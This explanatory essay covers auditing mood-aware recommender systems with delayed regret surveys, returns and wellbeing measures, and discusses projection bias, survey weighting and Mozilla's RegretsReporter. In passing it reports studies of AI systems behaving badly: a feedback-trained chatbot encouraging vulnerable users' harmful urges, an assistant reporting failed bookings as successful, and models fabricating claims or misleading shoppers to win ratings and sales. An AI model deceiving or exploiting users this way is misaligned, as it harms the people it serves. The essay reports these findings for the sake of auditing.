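# Regret, refunds and delayed wellbeing as outcome measures in recommender audits

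## What an audit must show, and why clicks and purchases cannot show it

A recommender system is software that decides which items a person sees, such as the products at the top of a shopping app or the next video in a feed. Some recommenders adjust their choices to how the person seems to feel. This can help people, since they want different things on a bad evening than on a good one, but it can also be used to sell them things they will later regret buying. In an audit, a regulator, an outside researcher or the company itself tries to find out which of these is happening.

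Suppose a user is scrolling slowly through a shopping app at 11:30 at night. The app infers from the hour and the scrolling that the user's mood is low, and it moves a $60 weighted blanket to the top of the screen. The user buys it. They might sleep better under the blanket and use it all winter. Or it might arrive three days later, when the mood has passed, and sit in its box while the user is $60 short for the week. The company's log would have the same entry in either case, recording that the app showed the blanket and the user bought it.

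### How mood gets into a recommendation

A recommender policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show, given its data on the user and the situation. The blanket was a mood-contingent recommendation, meaning that it depended on the user's measured or inferred emotional state at that moment.

The simplest way to learn a user's mood is to ask. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) describes a music service, Deezer, that lets listeners pick one of six moods, and a recipe recommender with sliders for users to set how they feel. Other systems infer mood from behaviour. One music recommender in the survey records how many keys the user presses, how long they hold each one down, and the same two measures for mouse clicks. It stores these numbers with every track the user chooses, and later suggests tracks that people chose when their numbers were similar.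 Nothing in the system is labelled "sad", so a company could run it and truthfully say that it has no mood variable.

Other signals, such as the time of day, scrolling speed and a long spell of rain, are proxies that correlate with mood but don't measure it. Almost every recommender already has some of these, so its policy can come to depend on users' moods without anyone deciding that it should.

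This happens through training. Suppose the company trains the policy for conversion, the share of recommendations that end in a purchase. The log records the context, the item shown and whether the user bought it, and each round of training raises the scores of items that sold in similar contexts. If 4 in 100 people scrolling slowly at midnight buy the app's usual picks and 7 in 100 buy comfort goods, training raises the score of comfort goods in that context. The policy then shows more of them there, without any engineer having to write a rule about sad people.

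The closest experiment on how far this can go used chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy-style chatbot about urges such as drug use, and only some of them would reward it for encouraging the urge. Even when those users were 2% of the population, the model learned, without being instructed to, to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else decent advice. These cues were much stronger than a signal such as scrolling speed, though, because the researchers had another model write the vulnerable users' descriptions to imply that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot.

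An older simulation, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), includes an actual recommender. The trained policy first profiled each simulated user, then polarised them, and only then recommended content that matched their preferences. It did the same with users who were not in its training data. It learned this strategy even though a crude baseline policy earned a similar total reward.

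Rewarding an outcome rewards every means of reaching it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had a language model play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and rewarded it for how far it moved a simulated juror towards conviction. After training, the juror moved further, and the model's fabricated claims per trial rose to more than four times their earlier number. Logical appeals also went with larger shifts in the juror's belief, and the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. In simulated selling, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

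These simulations make it plausible that a shop's recommender would gradually come to exploit low moods if shoppers buy more when they feel low. An audit is needed to find out how often real recommenders do this.

### The quantity an audit wants

An auditor needs to compare the mood-aware policy with a state-blind policy, which is the same recommender with the mood signal and its close proxies withheld. If the company deletes the mood score but leaves in the hour and the scrolling speed, training can recover most of the deleted information from them. A comparison with no recommendations at all would be wrong, because a shop without mood detection still recommends things and people still buy some of them at midnight.

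Write *s* for the user's state (low mood, in the example) and *W* for the user's later welfare, meaning how well off they are once the mood has passed and they have lived with the choice. The audit wants

Δ(*s*) = E[*W* | *s*, mood-aware policy] − E[*W* | *s*, state-blind policy]

where E stands for the average over users who are in state *s*. When Δ(*s*) is negative, the policy has used people's state to obtain acceptances that leave them worse off than the state-blind policy would have, and that is exploitation. When it is positive, the policy has used their state to serve them better, and that is responsiveness.

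Under this definition, a user who would have bought the same blanket under the state-blind policy adds nothing to Δ, even if they come to hate it, because the mood detection did not cause the purchase. Δ also does not depend on the designers' intentions, so a system built to help users can still have a negative Δ. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) describes a system meant to promote emotional wellbeing, but its ethical statement acknowledges a risk of unintended emotional manipulation.

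Because Δ is an average, it can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a policy targets 2% of low-mood users, as the chatbot did, and leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 30 dollars, while the other 98% gain a dollar each. The average is a gain of 38 cents. An auditor who has any way of identifying the more vulnerable users should compute Δ for them separately.

Measuring a recommendation's effect is hard because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) faced this problem in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, where they wanted to know whether following a recommendation leaves a traveller better off than the traveller's own choice would have. They also point out that withholding recommendations at random on a large scale raises ethical and commercial objections, so they used simulation. An audit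 of a live system has to estimate the difference between groups of users instead, ideally from a randomised experiment.

### Why engagement rises either way

Immediate engagement is whatever the system records at or near the time of the recommendation, such as clicks, watch time, purchases and on-the-spot ratings. Companies have a lot of this data and get it immediately, so it would be very convenient if it could substitute for *W*.

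Some invented numbers show why it can't. Take 1,000 users in low mood. Under the state-blind policy 40 of them buy something. Under the mood-aware policy the same 40 buy and are just as happy with what they get, and another 30 buy the blanket. Now give the story its two endings:

| | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, state-blind policy | 40 | 40 |
| Purchases, mood-aware policy | 70 | 70 |
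| Extra revenue | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| What the blanket is worth to each extra buyer, once the mood has passed | $80 | $25 |
| Gain or loss per extra buyer, at a price of $60 | +$20 | −$35 |
| Δ per low-mood user | +$0.60 | −$1.05 |

The company can observe the first three rows on the night, and they are identical in both cases. A flawless randomised experiment with purchases as its outcome would correctly show a 75% increase each time, but it would not show the sign of Δ.

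This is a problem even for a company that wants only to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host would not have this doubt about a bowl of salad.

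In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with some probability; otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Sessions get longer if the content stays worthwhile for longer or if the impulsive self takes over more of the decisions. The first change makes the user better off, but the second can make them worse off. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell which change it has produced.

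*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models the same conflict as a single choice. Each option has an enrichment value *u*, which is what the user really gets out of it, and a temptation value *v*, which is its pull in the moment. The user picks the option with the highest λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*, where λ is the weight on enrichment. The paper is about films and videos, but the model also fits the blanket purchase. Suppose buying the blanket has *u* = 2 and *v* = 9, while closing the app and going to sleep has *u* = 6 and *v* = 2. With λ = 0.3, buying scores 6.9 and sleeping scores 3.2, so the user buys. If λ is 0.8 instead, the scores are 3.4 and 5.2, and the user goes to sleep.

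Anwar and colleagues assume that people put more weight on enrichment when they give feedback than when they choose, because rating something takes more reflection than grabbing it. If so, what a user says afterwards carries information that the choice did not. This is an assumption of the model, and a reasonable one, but how much reflection a person manages must depend on when someone asks. (The model also gives each user one fixed weight for choosing. A λ that drops on a bad evening is an extension of it, though a natural one.)

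Asking buyers at the checkout whether they are happy with their purchase doesn't solve the problem, because they are still in the mood that made the blanket attractive and it hasn't arrived yet. In another of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to report failed bookings as successful, because the simulated users could not see the failure and rewarded reports of success. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Affective AI Safety* that self-reports collected at the time cannot be the only ground truth for emotional harm, because people do not always recognise the harm while it is happening.

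### Projection bias

There is a specific reason to expect mistakes when people buy in a passing mood. Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), count day-to-day mood swings among the things that change tastes. They model a person in state *s′* who predicts how much they will enjoy *c* in a future state *s*:

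predicted utility = (1 − α) *u*(*c*, *s*) + α *u*(*c*, *s′*)

With α = 0 the user's prediction is correct, and with α = 1 they think they will always feel as they do now. Suppose the blanket is worth 90 dollars to the user in a low mood and 25 on an ordinary evening, and most evenings are ordinary. With α = 0.6 the user predicts an ordinary-evening value of 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 90 = 64 dollars, and pays 60. They know they will want the blanket less when they feel better, but they underestimate how much less.

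The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment on hunger by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues report. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, right after lunch, when they could expect to be full. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who were full. Schilbach's lecture slides, *Psychology and Economics* (2020), describe a study in which recovering heroin addicts said how much they would pay for an extra dose of a heroin substitute the following week. The median was 60 dollars when they were due for a dose and 35 when they had just had one. The study had only 13 participants, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

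Extending the theory from hunger and craving to low mood is partly an extrapolation, though Schilbach lists anger and sadness among the states for which there is evidence. The theory implies that people in a low mood overvalue whatever the mood makes attractive and undervalue the rest, so they need not buy more of everything. A gym membership, for example, might sell worse at midnight than at noon.

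This bias is worrying for recommenders because they give people many chances to buy. A biased person who gets one chance is as likely to pass up a good purchase as to make a bad one. If they get many chances, and buying is easier than undoing the purchase, they buy too much on average. A shopping app offers a chance every evening, and a policy trained for conversion will tend to offer the blanket on the evenings when the person overvalues it most. The working-paper version of 2000 suggested mandatory cooling-off periods for some consumer decisions, and economists have since looked for evidence of the mistake in clothing returns and car purchases.

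### Two meanings of regret, and four later signals

The user in the bad ending feels regret, but computer scientists who build recommenders use that word for something else. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Its cumulative regret is the payoff it would have collected by always choosing the best option, minus the payoff it did collect. If the payoff is a sale, an algorithm that learns how well blankets sell at midnight reduces its regret, whether or not the user later regrets buying one.

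User regret is the user's later judgement that they would rather not have accepted the recommendation. It can easily rise while the regret an engineer measures falls, so an engineer's report of falling regret should not reassure an auditor. Uğurel and Yabe make a similar distinction between what the platform lost by recommending badly and what the user lost by following the recommendation. Their measure is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the recommended one, so a user could score high on it without feeling any regret.

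User regret is one kind of evidence about *W*, but it has to come after the mood has passed. Four signals can come late enough, though the delays are approximate.

| Signal | What it records | Who holds it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret surveys | Answers to a question about whether the user would accept the item again | The platform, or researchers with their own panel | Minutes to weeks |
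| Crowdsourced regret reports | Recommendations that volunteers flag as ones they regret | The organisation that collects the reports | Minutes to days |
| Returns, refunds and cancellations | An attempt to undo the purchase | The seller, and partly the payment company | Days to weeks; months for subscriptions |
| Follow-up measures of wellbeing | Mood, life satisfaction or similar, from repeated questionnaires | Researchers, or the platform if it runs the study | Weeks to months |

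For the blanket, these would be a survey answer the following week, a complaint to a campaign, a return, and a slightly lower or higher score on a wellbeing questionnaire in the spring. The user may well produce none of them. Even if the user returns the blanket, the auditor learns only that this purchase went wrong, and the state-blind policy would have led to some returns too.

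## Regret surveys and ratings given in hindsight

The simplest way to find out whether someone is glad they accepted a recommendation is to ask them later. In a regret survey, researchers send people a question or two after the mood in which they accepted has had time to pass. The answers need careful interpretation because they depend on who replies, how the question is worded, how long the researchers wait, and how people feel on the day they answer.

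### A regret survey, step by step

If the company behind the shopping app agreed to an experiment, the app could randomly assign users to the mood-aware or state-blind policy whenever it inferred that their mood was low. The randomisation has to happen among low-mood users because, if the auditor compared people the app had targeted with people it had not, the targeted group would contain more unhappy people from the start.

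A week later the auditor writes to the buyers in both groups and asks, "If you could go back to that evening, would you still buy this?" By then the parcel has arrived and most low moods that lasted only an evening have passed, although a buyer who was depressed may well still be.

Most buyers won't answer, and those who do may be unusual. Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 buyers who got the mood-aware policy:

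| | Asked | Answered | Answered "no" | "No" as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent shoppers | 400 | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Occasional shoppers | 600 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| All buyers | 1,000 | 180 | 36 | 20% |

The raw regret rate of 20% is too low, because frequent shoppers gave two-thirds of the answers but make up only 40% of the buyers. The usual correction weights each answer by the number of buyers it represents. A frequent shopper's answer represents 400/120 = 3.33 buyers, and an occasional shopper's represents 600/60 = 10. The weighted count of "no" is then 12 × 3.33 + 24 × 10 = 280 out of 1,000, or 28%.

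Weighting works only if, within each type of shopper, the people who answer resemble the people who don't. A buyer who regretted the blanket enough to delete the app probably won't answer a survey about it. If the auditor assumes nothing about the 820 buyers who didn't respond, the true regret rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 85.6%.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study of video surveys at Meta, weighted answers by age, region, time on the platform and how much people used it. After weighting, the remaining gaps on these characteristics were below a tenth of a standard deviation. The study did not weight by mood. If people in a low mood tend to ignore surveys, a sample can match the user base on age and region and still contain too few of the people an audit of mood targeting needs to study. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate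 Bias*, a paper by Google researchers, addresses a related problem for a large recommender that uses predicted satisfaction in its ranking.

Low response rates also make surveys slow. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 20% to 24% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,700 answers in each group. At a 2% response rate, that takes about 84,000 questions per group. A personal message to buyers should get a higher response rate than a question box under a video, but an auditor who wants separate results for vulnerable users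 will need several times as many answers.

The last step, turning the answers into a result, is easy to get wrong. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 low-mood users bought something under the state-blind policy and 70 did under the mood-aware one. Suppose everyone answers, and 4 of the original 40 buyers would not buy again. Of the 30 extra buyers, 3 would not buy again in the good ending and 21 would not in the bad one.

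| Per 1,000 low-mood users | State-blind | Mood-aware, good ending | Mood-aware, bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would still buy | 36 | 63 | 45 |
| Would not buy | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Regret rate among buyers | 10% | 10% | 36% |

Regrets rise even in the good ending because more people bought something. A user who never saw the blanket cannot regret buying it, even if it would have helped them sleep better. An auditor who counted only regrets would therefore favour a shop that recommends nothing. Subtracting the state-blind column gives a fairer picture. Compared with the state-blind policy, the mood-aware policy produced 27 more glad buyers and 3 more sorry ones in the good ending, and 9 more glad buyers and 21 more sorry ones in the bad ending.

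Counting the people who report regret gives the same weight to someone who wishes they had picked the grey blanket and someone who missed a bill. The auditor can also ask people how much money they would want back, or ask them to rate how strong their regret is, but must then decide separately how far regret amounts to harm.

### What different questions measure

The question "Do you regret buying this?" suggests an emotion the user may not have had. "Would you buy this again?" avoids that problem, but someone who loves their blanket may say no because they only need one. Auditors want the user's present view of a past choice, and they can get closer to it by asking the user to imagine going back to the evening of the purchase.

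Platforms mostly ask about something else:

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| Would you still choose this if you could go back? | The user's later judgement of the choice, compared with their other options |
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | The experience at that moment |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | The video's value compared with the time it took |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | How well the item fits the user's tastes |
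| How likely are you to come back for more like this? | A prediction of the user's own behaviour |

The questions overlap but are not interchangeable. In the Meta study, users' average answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time, and at 0.58 with their answers about interests. For videos about learning or motivation, answers about returning were more closely related to the "worth your time" answers, while for videos about celebrities and fashion they were more closely related to the answers about interests.

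Asking people afterwards whether they disliked a post can reveal dislike that clicks don't show. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a Knight-Georgetown Institute expert group, cites a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people on Facebook engage more with posts that come closer to breaking the rules, even when they later report disliking those posts. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues object that Facebook's ranking helps create it by rewarding people for making such posts.

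A survey question can also easily produce a large number and little information. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to a Chinese site for software developers whether they feel frustrated, annoyed or that their time has been wasted when they spend a long time on a recommended item and then find that it doesn't interest them. Of the respondents, 59% said yes. The wording probably encouraged agreement, since it describes an annoying situation and offers three ways to agree. The figure shows that many people recognise the experience, but it cannot serve as a regret rate, because the question wasn't about a particular recommendation and the answers don't show how often the experience occurs.

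### A shopping experiment with ratings before and after

An experiment with shopping chatbots gives the clearest demonstration that a later rating can reverse an earlier one. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a chatbot from the same language model. They trained the first with the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give replies that raters prefer. The rater judged each conversation as soon as it ended. They trained the second with what they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater saw how the purchase had turned out before judging the conversation. A larger language model played the customer and the rater during the training of both versions.

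The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific. They drew 10 shopping scenarios at random from a larger set. Each person took part in one scenario, and in each scenario 10 people used the RLHF chatbot and 10 used the RLHS one.

Each participant saw a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and it answered with replies the researchers had generated beforehand. They then bought a product or left without buying, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

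They also calculated what they call true utility, which is 0 for someone who buys nothing and −1 for someone whose product doesn't meet the requirement. Anyone else scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, so the best possible score is 1.

| Average result | RLHF chatbot | RLHS chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
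| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The worse chatbot's immediate rating was 0.05 higher, so someone choosing on immediate ratings might have picked it. After people learned the facts, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell by more than a point and the other's barely changed. The differences between the chatbots in hindsight rating, regret and true utility are all far larger than chance would explain. Among people who used the RLHF chatbot, immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility, although with about 100 people a weak correlation could easily go unnoticed.

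The study leaves out three things that matter for an audit of mood targeting. Liang and colleagues did not measure or vary mood, and no participant spent their own money or received a television. The median participant finished the whole task in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so there was almost no delay.

The RLHF chatbot harmed people by misinforming them, for example by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, and one line of text was enough to correct the mistake. The mistake with the weighted blanket comes from projection bias, without anyone lying to the buyer. A line of text can't return the buyer to an ordinary mood, so the auditor has to delay the rating until the mood passes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ratings on the spot can miss bad purchases, but weaker evidence that a hindsight rating would catch purchases that were bad because of a passing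 mood.

The regret rates are also specific to the set-up. Returning an imaginary television takes one click, but returning a real one means finding a box and booking a courier, so some people who regret the purchase will keep it.

### How long to wait

Waiting longer to ask people about regret is not always better, because what they regret changes over time. In *The Experience of Regret* (1995), Gilovich and Medvec argued that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. For example, someone may be miserable this month about taking a bad job, but still be thinking decades later about a good one they turned down.

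In *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006), Kivetz and Keinan found a similar pattern for self-control decisions, which are closer to shopping. Regret about choosing pleasure over work or duty faded with time, while regret about passing up the pleasure grew. Their explanation was that guilt about indulging is sharp but soon wears off, while the sense of having missed out on life lasts.

A weighted blanket at midnight is a small indulgence. If the pattern holds for it, an auditor who asks the next morning will catch the guilt at its strongest, and the mood-aware policy will look bad. An auditor who asks a year later will find fewer sorry buyers, and perhaps some people who saw the blanket, closed the app and now wish they had treated themselves. The policy would look better in the second survey, even if the blanket had been equally useful all along. (Life regrets are about careers and marriages, of course.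 Many people will have no opinion a year later about a $60 purchase, and some will have forgotten it.)

The best time to ask about regret depends on the item. The aim is to measure later welfare, which for a blanket suggests asking between a few weeks and one winter after the purchase. It is safer to ask twice, say after one week and after two months, and to fix both dates before seeing any data. Otherwise a company could wait until the regret has faded, or a critic could choose the morning after the purchase. The auditor should also ask people who saw the item and declined it, because a survey limited to buyers misses regret about not buying.

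### Mood on the day of the answer

Someone who is unhappy when the survey arrives may judge everything more harshly, including a good purchase. The classic evidence is *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being* (1983), in which Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported lower life satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. The explanation is that people use their current feeling as information about the question, unless they notice that the feeling has another source.

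The weather result has not held up well. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (2013), Lucas and Lawless found almost no relationship between weather and reported life satisfaction among more than a million Americans. Passing moods may therefore affect survey answers less than the classic study suggests. But an audit of mood targeting is unusually exposed to this effect, because the app selects people who are in a low mood and some of them will still be in one when the survey arrives.

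Suppose that 30% of people in a low mood and 20% of everyone else report regret, whatever the app showed them. An auditor without an experiment compares users the app targeted with users it didn't. When the survey goes out, 60% of the targeted users are still low, compared with 20% of the comparison users. The regret rates are

targeted: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%

comparison: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%

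The targeted users report nearly a fifth more regret even though the recommendations had no effect. A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion that the recommendations increased regret.

The experiment described earlier avoids this error. If the app randomises among low-mood users and the recommendations do nothing, about 60% of both groups will still be low a week later, and both will report a regret rate of 26%. When randomisation isn't possible, the auditor can ask people how they feel now before asking about regret, then compare the groups separately among people who feel low and among everyone else. In the example, both groups have a regret rate of 30% among people who feel low and 20% among the rest, which correctly shows no difference between them.

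Comparing people only with others in the same mood can hide some of the effect the auditor is looking for. If buying a blanket left someone short of money and therefore miserable, their present mood is part of the harm. In a randomised experiment, it is better to report the unadjusted difference first and use the mood question only as a check.

### Would the platforms' own surveys detect exploitation?

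Several platforms already collect more survey answers than an outside auditor could. In January 2026, Meta described how it surveys users of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, then trains a model on them to predict how other users would rate other videos.

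The first result supports the case against relying on engagement. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules for guessing interest classed as matches, users rated only 48.3% as matches. The survey model raised this figure, the precision, to 63.2% and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. It also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. When Meta tested the predictions in ranking on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

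Bakhshi and colleagues compared that question with two others, collecting about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each in 18 countries. Their own question asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like the one just shown. They tested which answers helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. A model with no survey answers was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answers about returning raised its accuracy to 83.0%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

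They then added predicted survey answers to the ranking for a 14-day test. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, barely more than the margin of error of 0.026. Signs of unwanted content changed more, with reports of content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points.) *USM* (2024) describes a similar result from another survey model, with 1.75% fewer reports and 2.57% fewer dislikes after launch.

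These surveys help platforms remove things that people know they don't want, but they can miss exploitation through mood, because people want the thing at the time. Meta counts mood among the things that make a video match someone's interests, along with audio, production style and motivation. If a recommender became better at finding what appeals to a sad person at midnight, the interest score should go up, whether or not the person was grateful the next day. Purchases have the same defect as a measure, since they also reflect what the person wanted at the time.

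A question about returning asks about a later time, but the answer is still a forecast, and users make it in the mood that concerns the auditor. Suppose a user's wish to see more would rate 2 out of 5 on an ordinary evening but rates 5 in the present low mood. By the formula for projection bias, with α = 0.6 as before, the user predicts 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8, close to "likely". Bakhshi and colleagues asked the question right after the video so that the experience and the emotional response would still be fresh. That timing is sensible for learning how users reacted to the video, but it is bad for an audit because the user's current mood biases the forecast.

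Retention, the outcome they predict, is also a doubtful measure of welfare. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) lists purchases as an ambiguous signal, because of impulse buying, and survey answers and long-term retention as clear ones. But as Zou and colleagues point out, people also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have nowhere else to go. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning, regrets it, and does the same the following night counts as retained. Retention can also be low among satisfied customers, since someone happy with a weighted blanket may not open the shopping app for a month.

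The 2025 version of *Retentive Relevance* presents the work as capturing long-term intentions. Bakhshi and colleagues are more careful in the 2026 version, which is the one to rely on. They state that next-day returns and a 14-day test do not establish an effect on longer-term value to users.

### What happens when a platform trains on the answers

Few users answer surveys, so platforms use models to predict how others would answer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives examples from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which use the predictions in ranking. Li and colleagues go further and train Kuaishou's ranking model on new answers as they come in. Ranking this way is probably better than ranking by clicks alone, but it changes what an auditor can learn from the answers.

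Predicted survey answers can be wrong in the cases that matter most. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that, at several platforms, the same prediction model worked better for some types of content than for others. Suppose a shop surveys 1,000 people who bought something quickly. Of these, 900 bought in the daytime and 85% of them are satisfied, while 100 bought at midnight and 50% of them are satisfied. A model that uses only the speed of purchase will predict 81.5% satisfaction for all of them. If the shop promotes whatever sells quickly and midnight purchases grow to half of the total, the model will still predict 81.5%, although true satisfaction will have dropped to 67.5%.

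New survey answers would correct the model if people gave them a week later, but not if the shop asked at checkout. Kuaishou can ask its question once someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video. Li and colleagues found that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual, and took this as evidence that the answers are valid. This is less reassuring for an auditor, who is interested in cases where engagement and later judgement differ.

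The other problem is that training on a rating can change what it means. In simulations by Liang and colleagues, training a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised the ratings while true utility fell below zero. They argue that customers who rate a conversation are rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and that the chatbot gets a better score by making this prediction too optimistic. When the rater sees an outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, false optimism no longer raises the score.

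Meta trained its recommender to raise survey scores, so the 5.4% rise in high ratings shows that the training worked. Some other measure would be needed to show that users were better off. There is no sign that Reels misleads users as the simulated chatbot did, and a video feed has fewer ways to mislead than a salesman does, but the ratings can't rule it out.

Training on later answers is much safer than training on immediate ones, but it doesn't remove the problem. Liang and colleagues report a failure of their own method in which a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two machines were suitable, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 machine and said it was the only one that qualified. The customer bought it and would later find that it did have adjustable racks. This purchase scores 770/950 =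 0.81 on the paper's measure, so it was a mildly bad deal, but the customer had no reason to regret it. People can regret a choice only when they compare it with alternatives they know about, so a recommender trained on regret answers could improve its score by not showing them the alternatives.

An auditor therefore needs answers that the company has not trained on, preferably to a question the company does not use.

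### Surveys run by outsiders

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as a sign that a platform's design is failing its users' long-term preferences. It proposes that outside organisations survey users about regret to check whether a platform that claims to optimise for long-term value is doing so. If the outside organisation keeps the answers, the platform cannot train on them, and it cannot choose questions or survey dates that make it look good.

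An outside survey can't compare regret under the app's policy with regret under a state-blind one. Suppose 25% of an app's users report that they regret something it recommended last month. Some of them would also have regretted something under a state-blind policy, but the survey team can't tell how many. The team doesn't know which recommendations depended on mood or what mood the app had inferred, and users can't provide that information. A high figure would justify a closer look at the app, but it would not be evidence that the app exploits low moods.

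A company can give an auditor what they need to survey buyers without seeing the answers. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent party audit them. A company could run a state-blind group in a similar way and give the auditor a list of purchases with dates and group labels. The auditor would write to the buyers and keep the replies. The company would still control the randomisation and the list, so the auditor would have to check both, for instance by confirming that the two groups were similar before the experiment began.

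Without the company's help, outsiders can recruit their own panel, reach people through a browser extension, or ask volunteers to send in recommendations they regret. They then have to infer what prompted each recommendation.

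## Crowdsourced regret reports

The best-known attempt to collect regrets from volunteers is RegretsReporter, a browser extension for YouTube that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, launched in September 2020. In Mozilla's first study with the extension, volunteers flagged videos they regretted watching. The second was a randomised experiment on YouTube's feedback buttons. Neither study measured mood, and a video takes only the viewer's time, but an auditor of a shopping site could copy much of the method.

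### How volunteers reported a video

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes the first version of the extension. A volunteer who regretted a video clicked an icon in the browser while still on the video's page. This opened a form where they could pick a category, rate the problem's severity and add a comment. The extension then sent Mozilla the video's title, description, view count, link and entry point (how the volunteer reached it, such as through a recommendation or a search).

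Volunteers could also send a trail of the YouTube pages they had loaded before the report, up to five pages from the previous five hours. One trail led from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video attacking the moderator of a Trump debate. Research assistants read the trails and judged that 43.3% of the reported recommendations had nothing to do with what the volunteer had just been watching. Five pages is not much context, though, and a recommendation that looks unrelated might have depended on the time of day or on something the volunteer watched the week before.

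The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla needed this count to calculate the rate of regrets per video watched. The count also allowed volunteers who never reported anything to contribute to the results.

### What they reported

Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension. Only 1,662 of them (4.4%) sent any reports, for a total of 3,362, or about two each. Mozilla excluded two other volunteers, who had filed 231 and 109 reports, because the next most active person had filed only 65.

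A team at the University of Exeter assessed 1,141 of the reports against YouTube's rules. From these, Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended there, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Misinformation was the most common problem. The assessors were not experts in misinformation, and Mozilla presents their classifications as personal judgements.

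Volunteers whose reports fell outside the 12.2% may still have been right to complain, because people can regret an evening of harmless videos, just as they can regret buying a weighted blanket that has nothing wrong with it. For an audit of mood targeting, complaints about acceptable items are the most interesting, because the harm would come from when the recommender showed the item and to whom. An auditor who kept only the rule-breaking items would discard most of this evidence.

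### The 71% figure and the denominator

Of all the reports, 71% were about videos that YouTube had recommended. Mozilla presents this as evidence that the algorithm is the problem, but it also cites a YouTube executive's 2018 statement that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one is based on volunteers' reports and the other on everyone's viewing time, but 71% is close to what one would expect if recommended videos were no more regrettable than other videos.

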